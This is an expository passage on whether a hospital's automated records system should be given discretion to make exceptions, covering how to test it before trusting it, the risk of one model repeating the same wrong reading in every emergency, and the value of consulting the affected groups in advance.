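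The hospital can test its system before trusting it by letting clerks make the decisions for a while and recording what the system would have done. In an earlier calculation, giving the system discretion reduced the number of mistakes only if it made wrong exceptions in fewer than about 1.8% of the cases that deserved refusal. If it makes none in n such cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. The hospital would therefore need about 160 such cases without a wrong exception, or more than 800 if wrong releases were five times as bad as wrong refusals. It could collect that many ordinary requests quite soon. Emergencies with unconscious patients, where the system's judgment matters most, are rarer, so the hospital would have the least evidence for trusting it there.

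A model applies the same reading of a rule in every similar case, which also affects the choice. Suppose 500 emergencies of this kind arise in a year at the hospitals that use the system. If human clerks decided them and 60% favoured release, about 300 patients' doctors would get the record and 200 would not. One model with a settled reading would release all 500 records or none. If its reading were wrong, it would get every case wrong, whereas some of the clerks would get theirs right. This is a reason to be more cautious about letting a model weigh values than about letting a single clerk do so. The same risk arises equally when a model follows a badly worded rule.

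A system could spread the losses by favouring different parties in turn. That might be acceptable for small matters, such as whether a form needs one signature or two when the rule is unclear. But it would be hard to explain to an unconscious patient's family that the system favoured the lawyers in this release because it had favoured the doctors in the last one.

Repetition also reduces the time it takes, per case, to ask the parties. If representatives of the three groups met for two hours to decide what the system should do about unconscious patients, their combined time would be six hours, or about 43 seconds for each of the 500 cases. A clerk who sees one such case in a career could hardly call that meeting. A hospital about to install the system can hold it before the first emergency, and hold another when the system reports a case nobody anticipated.
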